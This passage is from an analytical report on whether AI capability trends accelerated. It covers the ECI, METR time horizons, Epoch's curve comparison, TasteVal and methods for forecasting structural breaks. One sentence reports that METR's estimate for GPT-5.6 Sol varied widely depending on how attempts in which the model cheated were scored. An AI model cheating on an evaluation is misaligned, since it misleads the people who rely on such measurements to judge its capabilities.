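A positive score means splitting the data improved the predictions. February, a placebo month, had the best score at 0.36. The four milestones have an average rank of 6.75, compared with an expected 6.5 for four months drawn at random. According to the paper's text, no milestone is in the top three, but DALL-E 2 is second in its table.

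Rafe and Das also measured how much the estimated links between patents and searches changed at each date, and the change was largest in the month ChatGPT was released. A researcher using only this measure could have reported a break in that month.

The study is weak evidence that the milestones had no effect. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so most patents filed in response to ChatGPT would have appeared after the period studied. Neighbouring months also share most of their data, so a real break in April would raise the scores of February and March too. With only twelve months to compare, even a first-place rank for ChatGPT's month would have been weak evidence of a break, because it would happen by chance one time in twelve.

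## Breaks found in measures of AI capability

Researchers have reported breaks in AI capability trends during 2024 and in December 2025. Several measures show the 2024 break, but its cause is disputed. The evidence for the December 2025 break comes from a single new benchmark.

### The ECI in April 2024

Epoch AI dates a break in the ECI's frontier series to April 2024, when the pace rose by about 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the same month in its text (but March in a chart caption), with slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 units a year before and after the break on an older scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 points, and the slopes convert to 8.4 and 16.4 points a year. Both fits use Epoch's collection of benchmark scores, so their agreement is not independent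 confirmation.

The size of the acceleration depends on where the earlier record starts. In Epoch's table, the best score rose from 109.0 in December 2021 to 127.3 in April 2024, or about 8 points a year. The pace falls to about 4 points a year if the record starts with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and to 1.4 if it starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. The early scores are also uncertain. GPT-4's score of 125.8 has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than two years of progress at 8 points a year. Progress was faster after April 2024 with any of these starting points, but "90% faster" is only one of several defensible figures.

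### METR's time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

These periods overlap, so the figure for 2019 onwards includes the fast growth since 2024. The doubling times show that growth sped up, but not when. Epoch AI estimates that growth accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The break in the ECI came half a year earlier and was more than twice as large.

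METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%, which is too little to remove the acceleration. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If the full cut applied to the later half of the models since 2024, the doubling time would lengthen from 89 days to roughly 96.

The uncertainty about individual models is a bigger problem. Opus 4.6's interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or almost eleven months of progress at the fastest of the three rates. One reason is that few tasks are long enough to challenge it. METR went from 14 to 31 tasks that take humans at least eight hours, but with 31 tasks, a success rate of about half still has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

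Cheating is another source of error. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. Because the newest point is so uncertain, the series can't show whether the trend broke again in 2026.

### Four measures and eight curves

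Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough test of the 2024 break. It compares eight curves on four measures by how well each curve predicts the performance of models released after those used to fit it.

| Measure | What it covers | First fit uses data up to | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% horizon, in logs | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
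| Combined maths index | School competitions to research-level problems | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | January 2025 | No |

Epoch built the last two indices from results on individual questions, with a method similar to the ECI's.

The slowest-growing of the eight curves is a straight line. The next has two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The third curve is a line that bends once if BIC favours a bend. The other five accelerate smoothly: a line with a t × ln(t) term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

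After the first fit, Epoch added one observation at a time until the end of the data, refitting all eight curves each time. Its main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, because a run of quick releases can look like faster progress. In one version, it drew a straight line between successive records and scored the forecasts day by day. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

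On the three measures that accelerated, the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several smooth curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch does not claim to know the exact rate of growth. To decide which curves were close to the best, Epoch dropped observations and checked whether the ranking changed. It describes this technique as approximate and not a formal test.

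The winning pair of lines also relied partly on hindsight. No reasoning models existed in January or June 2024, so nobody could have fitted a line to them then, and the write-up doesn't explain how the pair predicted the first ones. The three measures that accelerated overlap. Some of the maths benchmarks feed into the ECI, and the *Rosetta Stone* paper found that its capability scores account for 85% of the variance in the log of METR's horizon. Three positive results out of four are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the measures were unrelated.

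On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests that laboratories have not trained models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a break.

### Research taste in December 2025

The largest reported break is in a measure of how well AI systems plan research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight AI research problems. Each model describes its experiments to a separate coding agent, which writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. Every model uses the same coding agent. The experiments can use at most 40 hours of H100 time. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same limits, and the best human attempt serves as the baseline.

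The main score, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert matches the model's 40-hour result in 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 0.25. If the model matches the expert's final 40-hour result in 20 hours, its multiplier is 2. GPT-4 scored 0.03. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

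Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a break with the Chow test and found one at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date (interval 6.6 to 54 months) and every 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0 months). Fewer than one in 1,000 simulations without a break gave a result this strong.

The fit uses only 17 models, six from before the break, which cover about two and a half years, and eleven from GPT-5.2 onwards, which cover just over nine months. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the intervals by redrawing tasks and runs at random 1,000 times, so the intervals don't account for chance in which models laboratories released. The break fell on the same date in 48% of the draws and usually at a nearby release in the rest. Without the two newest models, 82% of draws still showed a break, and the median doubling time after it was 3.0 months.

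The result differs for a second score, the performance multiplier, which ignores computing time and compares only the final results. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break (p = 0.12).

Diminishing returns may explain part of this difference. Suppose an expert's score is 0.5 after 2 hours, 0.8 after 10 and 1.0 after 40. A model that ends at 0.5 has a compute multiplier of 2/40, or 0.05. A model that ends at 0.8 has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25, and one that ends at 1.0 has a multiplier of 1. Small gains in the final score save the most computing time close to the expert's level. With these numbers, if final scores grew at a steady percentage rate, the compute multiplier would grow almost twice as fast between 0.8 and 1.0 as between 0.5 and 0.8. That is still much less than the 4.7-fold change Jaffe and Sherburn found. They also reduce the problem by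 comparing the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, instead of comparing every model directly with the experts.

Scores also depend on how long a model reasons. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest, a difference equal to about three and a half months of progress at the new pace. Some of the recent growth may come from models reasoning for longer about each experiment.

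### A change in training

The most common explanation of the 2024 break is that laboratories changed how they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study concentrate on those fields. Epoch cautions that "reasoning model" is shorthand for several changes made within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

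*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, expects this boost to be temporary. It estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A laboratory that spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without spending much more overall, but once the share reaches half, another tenfold increase would require a far larger budget.

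This explanation can fit the dates, even though the ECI bent in April 2024 and o1-preview came out in September. A fit that uses two lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump, so it puts the bend before the jump. Suppose the ECI jumped by 3 points in September (o1-preview beat the previous record by 2.9) and its pace rose from 8 to 15 points a year at the same time. Extended backwards, the new line would meet the old one 3/7 of a year earlier, in April.

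This can't be the whole explanation, because that previous record was already well above the old trend. Epoch's table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, with a May 2024 release date and a score of 132.3, five points above the April record. The score's interval runs from 125.2 to 134.0, so measurement error could account for the early rise. Laboratories may also have used more reinforcement learning before they released models that reason at length.

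### A change in what the tests measure

The trends in the ECI and the time horizon could also have bent because the mix of tasks changed, even if AI progress did not speed up. Suppose models' general knowledge improves by 5 points a year and their multi-step reasoning by 20. An index that gives reasoning a weight of 20% rises by 8 points a year. If new benchmarks raise that weight to two thirds, the index rises by 15 points a year, although neither skill is improving faster. Benchmark designers have a reason to shift the mix this way, since they need tests that the newest models can't already solve.

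Something similar could happen with time horizons, because METR's original suite combined many very short tasks with much longer ones. A longer task usually has more steps, and a model has to get all of them right. If its reliability on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on a task with ten independent steps rises from 60% to 74%. Steady improvement in reliability can therefore look faster once the frontier moves from short tasks to long ones.

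If this is right, the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weak evidence of acceleration, because both measures would have the same flaw. The result from WeirdML V2 fits the objection, since it is a single benchmark and shows no acceleration. But the result fits the training explanation equally well if laboratories didn't train models for the benchmark's unusual conditions.

Some evidence from time horizons counts against the objection. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises over a range of task lengths ending at 30 minutes, so growth should have slowed once horizons passed that length. In Lee's rounded figures, it sped up. Horizons doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, which had a horizon of 40 minutes, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. The unevenness that Fithian measured would therefore have hidden part of an acceleration rather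 than created one.

The best test would be to run old and new models on one fixed set of tasks with a wide range of difficulty. Jaffe and Sherburn did this on a small scale for one kind of research planning, and their results show little sign of the 2024 acceleration. GPT-4o had a compute multiplier of 0.06, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 had multipliers of 0.07 and 0.08, though all three intervals are wide. A changing mix of tasks can't explain the break in December 2025, because nearly all the models attempted the same eight problems.

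### Smooth acceleration

A third possibility is that progress has been speeding up gradually, in which case a break test would still find a break. METR's three doubling times allow a rough check. They correspond to 1.9 doublings per year since 2019, 2.8 since 2023 and 4.1 since 2024. If the log of the horizon followed a quadratic curve, moving the start of the data forward by one year would always add roughly the same amount to this rate. Moving it from 2019 to 2023 adds 0.9, or about 0.2 per year, while moving it from 2023 to 2024 adds 1.3. This favours a fairly sudden change over a quadratic, but the last figure depends on only a few models. Curves that bend more sharply near the end, such as an exponential in logs or a hyperbola, could also produce this pattern.

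Jaffe and Sherburn compare a single line only with broken lines, so their results can't rule out a smooth curve. A rough calculation with the same release dates suggests that if the trend were quadratic, the best split would fall at least half a year before December 2025. A curve that turns up more sharply could still produce a best split in December 2025.

### S-curves and the predicted plateau

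*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data are just as consistent with a coming plateau as with exponential growth. It fits an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon's growth in minutes begins to slow, is 6 June 2025.

This curve does not fit later models. Such an S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's January table lists a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released two months after the inflection point, so the ceiling should be about seven hours at most. Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours is above that ceiling, although the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is below it. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR calls measurements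 beyond 16 hours unreliable with that suite, but the model's true horizon would have to be less than half of 16 hours to fit under the ceiling.

The curve had appeared to fit past data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues calculated these errors on the horizons rather than their logarithms, so a 10% miss on a three-hour horizon counts about 2,000 times as much as a 10% miss on a four-minute one, and a few recent models dominate the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR fitted its line to logarithms, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

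Their main model is harder to test. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of AI models and one for their reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026 respectively. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off, so results from the AI models of early 2026 provide little evidence about which is right. METR's range for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 to over 270 hours, is too wide to help. In November, however, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly, which is evidence against a plateau that began in the summer.

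Ge and colleagues also prove that several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential for a long time, but their simplified model implies slowing growth on a log scale. Each technology contributes one unit of growth until it passes its inflection point, so with three technologies the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. In METR's series, growth instead sped up in 2024. The fitted model avoids this conflict by adding reasoning as a new factor only when reasoning models appear. That supports their broader point that growth may depend on further breakthroughs of this size, but it doesn't predict when the next one will come.

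### No clear second break in the ECI

As of September 2026, the ECI shows neither a plateau nor a clear second acceleration. Epoch AI's data as of 1 September show a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, scored 167. That is 17 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier, or a gain of about 16 points a year. The slowdown that *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts for 2026 or 2027 had not appeared either.

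This seems to conflict with METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. At its old pace of 15 points a year, the public frontier would have risen from 150.3 in early October 2025 to about 164 by Astra's release. At 1.9 times that pace, it would have reached about 176. With a quarterly standard deviation of 2.5 points, Astra's score of 167 is about five times as likely under the old pace as under the faster one. Both findings can be right, because one laboratory can speed up by catching up with its rivals, and in November 2025 Anthropic's best model scored four points below Gemini 3 Pro.

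Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted TasteVal's compute multiplier against ECI scores instead of dates. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2, and with every 4.6 points (interval 3.1 to 8.8) from GPT-5.2 onwards. Research planning therefore began improving faster relative to general capability, and would have sped up even if the ECI had kept rising at a constant pace.

An acceleration that began in the summer of 2026 would be too recent to detect. The 5-point alarm described earlier takes about ten months on average to detect a doubling of the ECI's pace, so it would sound around the spring of 2027.

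## Whether past variability gave warning of the breaks

A detection rule can only signal a break after it has begun. A range calculated from past data could have helped forecasters earlier if the scatter grew before the break, giving warning, or if the range was already wide enough to contain what followed. The frontier series of the ECI allows a small test of both possibilities.

### The ECI on either side of April 2024

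The next table uses the best score in Epoch AI's data on April 1 and October 1. The last two columns give the standard deviation of all half-yearly changes up to each date, which a forecaster would have put into the random-walk formula.

| Date | Best score | Standard deviation, record from April 2023 | Standard deviation, record from April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 118.6 | | |
| October 2022 | 118.6 | | |
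| April 2023 | 125.8 | | 5.1 |
| October 2023 | 125.8 | | 4.1 |
| April 2024 | 126.6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| October 2024 | 136.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| April 2025 | 142.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| October 2025 | 150.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

Estimated variability did not rise before the break. On the longer record, it fell for a year. On the shorter record, it was only half a point in April 2024, just before the pace of progress doubled, and then rose tenfold over the next six months.

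In April 2024, a forecaster with the shorter record had two past changes to use, of 0 and 0.8 points. The formula gives a forecast of 127.0 for October, and the outcome was 136.4, which is 14 estimated standard deviations higher. With only two changes, the t distribution is so wide that a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard deviations either side of the forecast, from 118.5 to 135.4. The outcome was just above that range.

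That conclusion depends on tenths of a point, and Epoch's refits shift old scores by about that much. If the April score were 126.9 and the October score 136.6, the miss would shrink to 9.6 standard deviations, and the interval would reach 139.6 and contain the outcome. The interval is of little use either way. Almost all of its lower half covers falls, and a record score cannot fall. It is wide only because two changes give little information about variability.

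The longer record contains four changes and gives a forecast of 128.6, with an interval from 116.2 to 140.9. This time the outcome falls inside the interval, about two standard deviations from the forecast. The interval is wide enough because the record happens to include an earlier jump, the 7.2 points that GPT-4 added in March 2023, which accounts for most of the extra width.

The break looks unremarkable if the measurement dates are moved to January and July, starting in January 2022. A forecast from January 2024 then gives 134.2 for January 2025, with a standard deviation of 8.6. The outcome was 142.3, less than one standard deviation above the forecast. On these dates, estimated variability fell after the break, from 4.9 points in January 2024 to 4.5 a year later. So the rise after the break depends on the choice of dates, but none of the three versions shows a rise before it.

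The test has two other weaknesses. Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the flat year before April 2024 may belong to the new trend. The index also didn't exist in 2024, and its scores for older models draw on later benchmark results, so a forecaster at the time had worse data than this test uses.

By October 2025 the shorter record contained five changes. They give a forecast of 159.7 for October 2026, with an interval from 139.6 to 179.7. GPT-6 Astra's September score of 167 falls within that interval. This interval is much more sensible than the one from April 2024, but only because the data now include the break.

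### A trend line from September 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a similar exercise, in which the researchers extended the frontier trend in a straight line from the start of September 2024. The line slightly underestimated the frontier over the following year. They had deliberately chosen the worst possible date, just before the first reasoning models, which then set every new record in their data.

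The error is larger on the ECI's scale. A line through the nine records in Epoch's table up to that date rises by 8.3 points a year and reaches 140.9 in September 2025. The best score by then was 150.0, after a gain of almost 18 points in a year, more than twice what the line implied.

The usual 95% interval around that line runs from 128 to 154 and contains the outcome. Again, the interval is wide mainly because of the early data. The first four records, from Gopher to GPT-3.5, range from 104.0 to 118.6 in just over three months, and their scores are very uncertain.

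A curve would have forecast the break no better than a straight line. Until April 2024 the ECI's progress appeared to be slowing, so any bend in the data was downwards, whereas the break was upwards. Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves includes several that accelerate smoothly, but it doesn't allow them to bend downwards, so fitted to the data from before the break they would have been almost straight. The comparison's earliest fits also use ECI data up to June 2024, so it doesn't test whether any curve could have forecast the break.

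The *Rosetta Stone* paper's three-year forecast would be too low if a break like the one in 2024 happened again. The forecast extends a trend of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, so uncertainty about the slope adds up to about 0.33 units either way over three years. The 2024 break raised the pace by 0.34 units a year. Another of that size would add about one unit over the same three years, three times the uncertainty from the slope.

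### How a break gets counted as variability

The ECI's standard deviation of 4.3 points in October 2025 mostly reflects a lasting change of pace rather than scatter. The first two changes average 0.4 points and the last three average 7.8, and the difference between these averages accounts for 89% of the sum of squared deviations. Around the separate averages, the standard deviation is only 1.7 points. Counting the change of pace as noise makes the next range too wide and puts its centre too low.

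GARCH models, which let variance react to recent returns and then drift back to a long-run level, have a related problem because breaks that they ignore can make shocks to variance look too persistent. *Persistence in Variance, Structural Change, and the GARCH Model* (Lamoureux and Lastrapes, 1990) shows, with both daily stock returns and simulations, that estimates of persistence are sensitive to such breaks. *Structural Change and long memory in the GARCH(1,1)-model* (Krämer and Tameze Azamo, 2006) gives conditions under which a shift in the mean pushes estimated persistence, the sum γ + β, towards 1.

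A shift in variance can have the same effect. Suppose a share has daily returns with a standard deviation of 2% for 500 days and 4% for the next 500, and the returns are independent within each half. Over the whole record, large returns are more likely to come from the second half, as do most of the days around them, so large squared returns tend to have other large ones near them. The correlation between squared returns 100 days apart is about 70% of the correlation between neighbouring days.

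In a GARCH model, this correlation is multiplied by γ + β each day. To match such a slow decline, γ + β must be about 0.996. That estimate implies that half the effect of one bad day remains after 190 trading days, although the real effect is gone by the next day. On day 500, just before variability doubles, a model fitted to the data so far would still forecast 2%.

### Why a shift in the average does the damage

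A model can be wrong in many ways and still give honest ranges. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, set out why shifts in averages are different, building on earlier work by Clements and Hendry. A simplified version of their model is

gain = a + b × (z − average of z) + noise

Suppose the gain is the ECI's quarterly rise and z is the growth in laboratories' computing power. A forecaster who doesn't know about z will make larger errors than one who uses it. But z is above its average about as often as below, so the errors cancel over time, and the forecaster can already tell from past errors how large they tend to be. If b doubles, the errors grow but still average zero.

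If a rises from 4 points to 8, every forecast is 4 points too low until the forecaster updates a. Knowing the true process before the break doesn't help, because a was 4 in that process. Past scatter need not give any warning either, because it depends on b, z and the noise, which show no sign of a future change in a unless the cause of that change affects them first.

Forecasters can reduce the errors that breaks cause by using methods that adapt quickly. One of the simplest is to forecast that the next gain will equal the last one. The table compares this method with forecasting the average of all earlier gains since April 2023. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

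| Period | Actual gain in the ECI | Error, average of earlier gains | Error, last gain repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to October 2024 | 9.9 | +9.5 | +9.1 |
| October 2024 to April 2025 | 5.9 | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| April to October 2025 | 7.7 | +3.6 | +1.9 |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 17.0 | +7.3 | +1.6 |

Both methods missed the break. Afterwards, forecasts based on the average past gain were too low every time, while forecasts that repeated the last gain were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. However, repeating the last gain carries all of its noise into the forecast. In a stable series with independent gains, this makes the error variance twice that of a forecast that uses the true average.

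Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, measured this trade-off in 1,000 simulated series. Each series had a shift that initially moved the outcome by four standard deviations of its noise. Every method that wasn't given the shift in advance missed by the full four standard deviations. A forecaster who then added the latest error to the next forecast had errors of about 1.5 standard deviations, while one who changed nothing still had errors of about 4.1. When the shift was one standard deviation or less, adding the latest error didn't help.

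### How much old data to keep

After a break, a forecaster doesn't have to choose between discarding the old data and giving every change equal weight. The old data can also stay in the average at a reduced weight. Let there be m changes before the break and n after it, all with standard deviation K, and let the average shift by δ. If the old average gets weight w and the new one 1 − w, then

expected squared error in the new pace = w² × (δ² + K²/m) + (1 − w)² × K²/n

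The first term contains the bias and the second the noise in the few new observations. The error is smallest when

w = (K²/n) / (δ² + K²/m + K²/n)

With 16 old changes, 4 new ones and a shift of one standard deviation, w is 0.19. The expected squared error is then 0.20K², compared with 0.25K² from the new data alone and 0.69K² from an equally weighted average of all 20 changes. Giving the old data a small weight therefore reduces the expected error when the shift is moderate.

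The ECI's shift was so large, with a δ of 7.4 points and a K of 1.7, that the old changes should get a weight of less than 2%. Using only the three half-years from April 2024 to October 2025 gives a forecast of 165.6 for October 2026, with a 95% interval from 149.9 to 181.4. This forecast is closer to Astra's 167 than the 159.7 from all five changes, and its interval is about a fifth narrower.

This comparison assumes that the forecaster knew by October 2025 when the break had happened. Also, δ and K come from the same few changes. If the recent gains were partly luck, the estimated shift is too large, and the formula discards old data that would have corrected the estimate.

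### Ranges that already include past breaks

Forecasters may not need to predict when breaks will happen. The forecast errors that Farmer and Lafond measured include the effects of past breaks, so a range based on those errors could have the right width even though it doesn't indicate when a break will occur. They judge that breaks are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast".

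Farmer and Lafond's results offer some support for this. If rates of progress kept changing, forecast errors should grow faster with the horizon than they do in a random walk with a fixed drift. Farmer and Lafond had thought this quite likely, but the errors grew at about the rate their model predicts. They also found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than the model predicts.

A forecast range can have the right coverage on average but be too narrow in years when a trend breaks. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 in most years, and of 3 in the one year in ten with a break. The pooled standard deviation is 1.34, so a 95% range extends 2.63 either side of the forecast. That range contains 99% of outcomes in quiet years but only 62% in break years. Average coverage is still 95%, so a check of coverage over many years would not reveal the problem.

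Farmer and Lafond's results also apply to the ECI only by loose analogy, because its points are not logs of costs. On their line, a technology's yearly standard deviation is roughly 0.76 times its rate of improvement, and their hindcasts suggest ranges about 1.4 times as wide as the simple formula gives. The table uses both figures to forecast the best score in April 2025 from the best score in April 2024, which was 126.6. The actual score was 142.3.

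| Start of the record | Past pace, points a year | Forecast | 95% range | Miss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 7.6 | 134.2 | 115–153 | 0.8 |
| March 2022 (GPT-3.5) | 3.9 | 130.5 | 121–140 | 2.3 |
| March 2023 (GPT-4) | 0.7 | 127.3 | 125–129 | 14 |

Only the longest record gives a range that contains the outcome. The rule bases the range's width on the past pace, so a slow year just before an acceleration produces a very narrow range. A similar rule also failed on GPU rental prices, which ended above its range on all three dates compared earlier. Those cases drew attention because the price rises were notable, so they overstate how often the rule fails. Still, a range based on pooled errors from other technologies can be too narrow for a measure with a short record.

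### How common large jumps are

A forecaster could instead look up how often technologies have broken from their trends. The largest such survey is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020. It covers 38 trends, including bridge spans, book production and explosives. For each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the old rate it represented.

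Twenty of the trends had at least one jump worth ten years of progress or more, and 15 had one worth at least a century. In 12 of those 15, the researchers judged that a jump of a century or more clearly departed from a well-established trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, caused a jump worth about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive. In the two AI cases, neither the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012 nor any chess program between 1984 and 2018 caused a jump of even ten years.

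The survey gives an upper limit because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Such impressions can be misleading. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, has a separate list of technologies, and a reply to it finds eight that are also in the survey. The post had rated seven of them as plausible big discontinuities and the eighth as a maybe, but AI Impacts' data confirmed only three. AI Impacts' own *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes jumps in an existing trend as quite rare.

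The yearly probability of a jump estimated from the survey depends on whether jumps are counted by year or by data point. Clear jumps of at least a century occurred about once per thousand years of an average trend, which gives a 0.1% chance of one in the next year. They also made up 1.4% of new data points, and the ECI has about six new records a year, so counting by record gives about 8%. The two estimates differ so much because many of the historical trends run for centuries with few data points.

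Measuring a jump in years of progress also works poorly for a series with a short history, because the result depends heavily on which earlier period sets the pace. The ECI gained 9.9 points between April and October 2024. At the pace of the year before, that is almost 13 years of progress in six months, enough to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. At the 8.3 points a year that Epoch estimates for the whole period before the break, the same gain put the index only about eight months ahead of the trend.

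The 2024 break was mainly a change of slope, and AI Impacts didn't count those systematically. It does mention several.

| Measure | Pace before | Pace after | Associated event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | Printing press |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ (1987) |
| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | Fairey Delta 2 (1956) |
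| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | First jet-propelled car |

The superconductor also caused a jump of 140 years, and the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft caused one of 19 years. A jump may therefore be a reason to suspect a change in slope. The strength of that reason depends on how many of the survey's 88 jumps were not followed by such a change, and the summary doesn't include that number.

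### Whether option prices anticipate jumps

Option prices can include the risk of a jump without indicating when it will come. Suppose a share usually moves by 2% a day, but each day has a 1% chance of a 17% fall. The standard deviation of its daily returns is √(0.99 × 2² + 0.01 × 17²), or 2.6%. Options on Nvidia implied almost exactly this daily volatility before the DeepSeek fall.

The same figure also fits a bell curve, under which such a fall is almost impossible, so a single implied volatility cannot show which of the two distributions traders believe in.

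Implied volatility gives warning of a jump only if it is unusually high beforehand. Nvidia's was 42% a year just before the DeepSeek fall, about the same as on an uneventful day in January 2026. A month before Jensen Huang resigned, it was only about 33%. Two shocks are too few to settle the question, and the options may have had different maturities. A fair test would compare how well implied volatility and past returns predict many jumps.

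### What an early warning would need

The 2011 paper by Castle and colleagues lists six conditions for forecasting a break. The break must have a cause that comes before it, information about that cause must exist, and the forecaster must have that information in time. The forecaster also needs a model that uses the information and a method for choosing that model, and the resulting forecasts must be accurate enough to be useful.

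The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 met only some of these. An undersea earthquake caused it, and nobody had usable information to predict the earthquake. Once the wave had formed, people could have predicted its arrival on distant coasts from its location and speed, but unlike the Pacific, the Indian Ocean did not yet have a warning system.

Past values of a series usually fail the second condition. Castle and colleagues separate the regular forces behind a series from the events that shift it. In Britain, economists could explain the demand for money by prices, incomes and interest rates until the Banking Act of 1984 shifted demand by allowing banks to pay interest on instant-access deposits. The relevant information was in the law, and no analysis of earlier money holdings could have revealed it.

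If a change in training caused the ECI's break, the information useful for predicting it was probably inside the laboratories. Outsiders got clear evidence of the change in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, and by then the index was already rising faster. Even someone who had known about the new method earlier would have needed to estimate how many points it would add to the index.

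Castle and colleagues had no clear example of anyone forecasting an economic break with such an approach. They suggested search-engine data and prediction markets as possible sources, but most of their practical advice is about what to do once a break has started. A successful forecast would also be hard to recognise, because if people trust a warning and act on it, the event may not happen and the forecast then looks wrong.

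In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked which AI results would make a large acceleration more likely, but the period the survey covers has not ended. So none of these signals has yet passed a test on AI data from after it was proposed.

Forecast errors may be the most practical signal of a break. Castle, Doornik and Hendry write in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend* that a run of growing errors in the same direction indicates that a trend has shifted. The ECI's errors against the line from September 2024 were 3.1 points in October 2024, 4.9 in April 2025 and 8.4 in October 2025. The line's past errors had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so only the October 2025 error was clearly unusual, and it came about a year and a half after the break.

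DRAM prices would have given a more useful warning. As prices rose from fiscal 2024 to 2026, Micron's yearly averages exceeded forecasts based on Farmer and Lafond's drift by 1.4, 2.1 and 3.9 yearly standard deviations. After the first two errors, a year before the largest rise, a forecaster could have calculated that a two-year error this large in this direction had only about a 2% chance, even allowing for autocorrelation.

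The signal looks better in hindsight than it would have at the time, because the count starts with the first of three rises and DRAM was chosen as an example because it surged. Someone who applied the same 2% threshold to all 53 technologies would expect about one false alarm in any two-year period.
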